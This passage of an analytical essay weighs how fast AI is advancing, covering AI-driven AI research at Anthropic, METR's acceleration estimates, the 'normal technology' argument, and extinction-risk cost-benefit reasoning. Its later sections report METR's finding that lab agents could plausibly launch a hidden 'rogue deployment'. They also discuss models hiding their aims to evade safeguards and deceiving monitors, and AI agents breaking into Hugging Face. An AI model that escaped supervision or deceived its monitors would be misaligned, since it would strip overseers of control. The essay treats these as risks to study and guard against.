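The companies also depend on investors' patience. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October 2026, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The main index of American chip stocks fell by a quarter over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise new money, but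 builders will still finish many of the data centres under construction, so a financial slump in 2026 might not noticeably slow the improvement of AI models until 2028.

Revenue could replace some of that money. You and Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI's annualized revenue tripled in a year to more than $40 billion, and that Anthropic's more than tripled in the first three months of 2026. They think both companies are growing about as fast as any company of their size ever has, or faster. This growth doesn't guarantee that the companies can pay for what they have ordered, but it makes a collapse in funding less likely.

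Data may run short as well. In 2024 Epoch AI projected that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Reinforcement learning partly avoids this limit where a computer can check the answers. It helps less, as Newsroom America notes, with work such as choosing a new research direction, where success takes a long time to confirm. A data shortage would therefore probably leave AI much better at mathematics than at judgement, roughly as it seems to be now.

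### AI that does AI research

AI could also speed up its own development. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and so would set off an "intelligence explosion". Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, regards both the explosion and the self-improvement supposed to cause it as speculative.

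Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records and other internal documents and sorted them into categories. Claude studied how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the result on a scale from no AI to full autonomy. No work reached full autonomy. "Led" is the level just below it, where the AI does most of a task and people only supervise.

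Claude was therefore grading Claude's work for the company that sells it. Even if the grades are fair, the share of work done by AI doesn't measure the speed of progress. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan made this point in September when he listed six things that readers of Anthropic's chart tend to confuse: delegating tasks, automating tasks, automating a whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. None guarantees the next. He observes that many software teams now let AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers and release products only moderately faster.

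METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) bears on one of those gaps because it examined whether progress had sped up. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks on it, interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and studying internal data. Salvaggio writes that Anthropic commissioned the report. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

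METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

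Gregory Lewis's objection about units also applies to these figures, because "twice as fast" assumes each point on the index is the same gain. The figures also come mainly from tasks with clear answers. And Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement of material they can't see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. But he notes that METR's team hadn't expected a large acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

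Anthropic's public estimate was lower. In August it said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Anthropic's safety policy describes progress at a factor of two as "dramatically accelerated", so a figure just under it was convenient. This is a good reason to distrust the company, but it also counts against the hype critique, because Anthropic gave the public only the less exciting part of its estimate three months before its share sale.

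Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers must work to double the pace of AI progress. Better models come from more compute and better methods, so if better methods alone double the overall pace, the methods must be improving two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important and researchers can't run more experiments, output grows with the square root of labour, so they would need four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because researchers find the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

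The agreement between those last two numbers is weaker support than it looks, because programmers badly misjudged their own speed in METR's earlier trial. Cotra says that naively extending the acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. Her arithmetic also gives a reason to doubt this, because if ten times the labour produces only twice the progress, another doubling would require another large increase in labour, which AI would have to supply quickly.

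In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now strongly expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he had thought. He is only moderately more inclined to expect an intelligence explosion afterwards, since a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow progress. This seems fair, because METR's findings are decent evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research at one company, but weak evidence that this will lead to further speedups.

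OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) takes a similar position. The company says it has an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days, and hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. It expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its counts of code and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks. People at OpenAI still decide which results to pursue.

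### AI as normal technology

In April 2025, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the fullest argument that capability is the wrong thing to watch, in an essay called *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to mean something like electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything, but over decades and under human control.

On speed, they distinguish inventing a method from building products with it, and both from changing how people work, which is slow. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came about forty years after the first power stations, once owners had rebuilt their factories around small motors on each machine and retrained their workers. Where mistakes can kill, adoption is slower still, and with good reason. American hospitals bought a tool for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, and an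 independent study found that it missed two thirds of the cases. On this view, even if models' time horizons double every few months, adoption still has to wait for regulators, insurers, managers and customers.

The other half of the argument concerns control. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change the world, and argue that an AI system has only as much power as people give it. A company that lets an agent spend money has its own reasons to limit the agent's access, keep records and install an off-switch. They doubt that anyone would give great power to a system that hadn't first proved reliable in less important tasks, and they expect a system that interpreted its goals with disastrous literalness to fail at those tasks. They would also put many defences outside the model, such as email filters, which can stop a fraudulent message whichever AI wrote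 it.

In his September note, Narayanan applies the same reasoning to AI research. Even if AI takes over every task that can be specified, he expects people to keep the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. He welcomes this bottleneck because it keeps people in control. He takes the possibility of losing it seriously, and thinks a fully closed loop of AI building AI would be a better target for regulation than computing power.

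The argument explains AI's small effect on profits better than any theory of sudden transformation does. It applies less well inside AI companies, which can adopt a new model the day it is ready, without waiting for customers or for approval from a body such as a hospital board. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI has sped up AI research even though it has spread slowly through the rest of the economy. The argument also applies less well to attacks. The factory owners in the essay had to rebuild before electricity could help them much, but attackers don't need their victims to adopt anything, as when AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

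The summer's break-ins also weaken the assumption that owners will restrain their systems out of self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the companies neglected ordinary precautions, and that the remedy is to enforce them. But enforcement gets harder as the number of agents grows. According to IT之家, Anthropic's automatic checks blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion agent actions in August. Another system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for a further check, and people review the 50 or so most urgent. That may be enough if the automatic systems choose the right records, but otherwise people are supervising very little.

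In a joint essay later in 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several of the people behind *AI 2027* found that they agreed on more than readers might expect. They accepted that AI would be a normal technology until someone built a system able to do essentially everything people can, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. They disagree mainly about whether such a system will arrive soon.

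### From capability to extinction

A superhuman AI could kill everyone only if it had an aim that endangers people, either its own or one given to it by a malicious user, and every safeguard against it failed. The two imaginary forecasters who both gave superhuman AI a 90% chance by 2040 could still disagree widely about this risk. The worried one might put the chance of such an aim at 70%, the chance that the safeguards then fail at 80%, and the chance that everyone dies as a result at 90%. Multiplied together, these give about 50%. The sceptic might put the same chances at 5%, 10% and 20%, which give 0.1%.

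Splitting a danger into stages can mislead, though. Each extra stage makes the combined probability smaller, and the stages here aren't independent. For example, a system that hides its aims has also evaded one of the safeguards. Capability affects the other stages too, since it may help models deceive their monitors but may also help monitors catch deception.

METR has published some evidence about aims and safeguards in current systems. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of whether agents could escape supervision, for which METR had access to the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing. Yet in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed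 with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. That agreement wasn't automatic, since in May METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the same kind of risk.

These findings are compatible, because a few unsupervised agents are far from a disaster. But they show that two of the three conditions can occur in a mild form before AI is superhuman. Both could get worse if AI builds its own successors. The Decoder reports Anthropic's concern that faults which are now rare could become more common and harder to understand, until people lost control of the models. Nobody has observed this, and one of the two forecasters' main disagreements is whether training would correct such faults or pass them on.

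### When precaution pays

Nobody needs to settle on a p(doom) before deciding what to do about it. A precaution is worth its price when

reduction in the probability of harm × size of the loss > cost of the precaution

At $1 million per life, the death of all 8 billion people would be a loss of roughly $8,000 trillion. American agencies use a much higher figure per life, and this estimate leaves out future generations. The table compares a modest precaution that costs $100 billion with a long pause in AI development that costs $5 trillion, mostly in delayed benefits. Each is assumed to remove a tenth of the risk, except in the last row.

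| Person | Chance of extinction | Reduction | Expected benefit | Worth $100 billion? | Worth $5 trillion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried forecaster | 45% | 4.5 points | $360 trillion | Yes | Yes |
| Sceptic | 0.09% | 0.009 points | $720 billion | Yes | No |
| Worried forecaster who thinks rivals would carry on | 45% | None | $0 | No | No |

The sceptic should support the modest precaution even though he thinks extinction very unlikely. The person in the last row should oppose both precautions, although she thinks extinction almost as likely as not, because she expects any company that slows down to lose its place to a less careful one. Anthropic made the same argument when it dropped its promise to pause. If a precaution put the least careful developer in front, it would increase the risk, and a larger potential loss would strengthen the case against it.

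People who accept the same time horizons and incident reports can therefore want opposite policies. They may disagree about whether a rule would work abroad, or how many lives a delayed medicine would have saved. Someone who counts the generations that would never be born will put the loss far higher than $8,000 trillion.

That last choice exposes a weakness in the rule. If the possible loss is large enough, the rule justifies almost any expense to reduce its probability by one in a billion, and anyone can invent a catastrophe with a one-in-a-billion chance. Narayanan and Kapoor think probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to base policy on. They prefer resilience, meaning measures such as better cyberdefence and incident reporting that help under many assumptions. They also warn that restricting AI to a few trusted companies would concentrate power and create single points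 of failure.

They have a point about drastic measures, whose value depends heavily on numbers that nobody can estimate well. But a government still has to choose even if it doesn't name a probability, and if it does nothing, it is acting as if the measures' expected benefit were smaller than their downsides.

Some precautions can be justified without estimating the risk of extinction. Suppose a company could lower the yearly chance of a billion-dollar break-in by five percentage points by spending $20 million a year to isolate its hacking tests properly. The expected saving would be $50 million a year.
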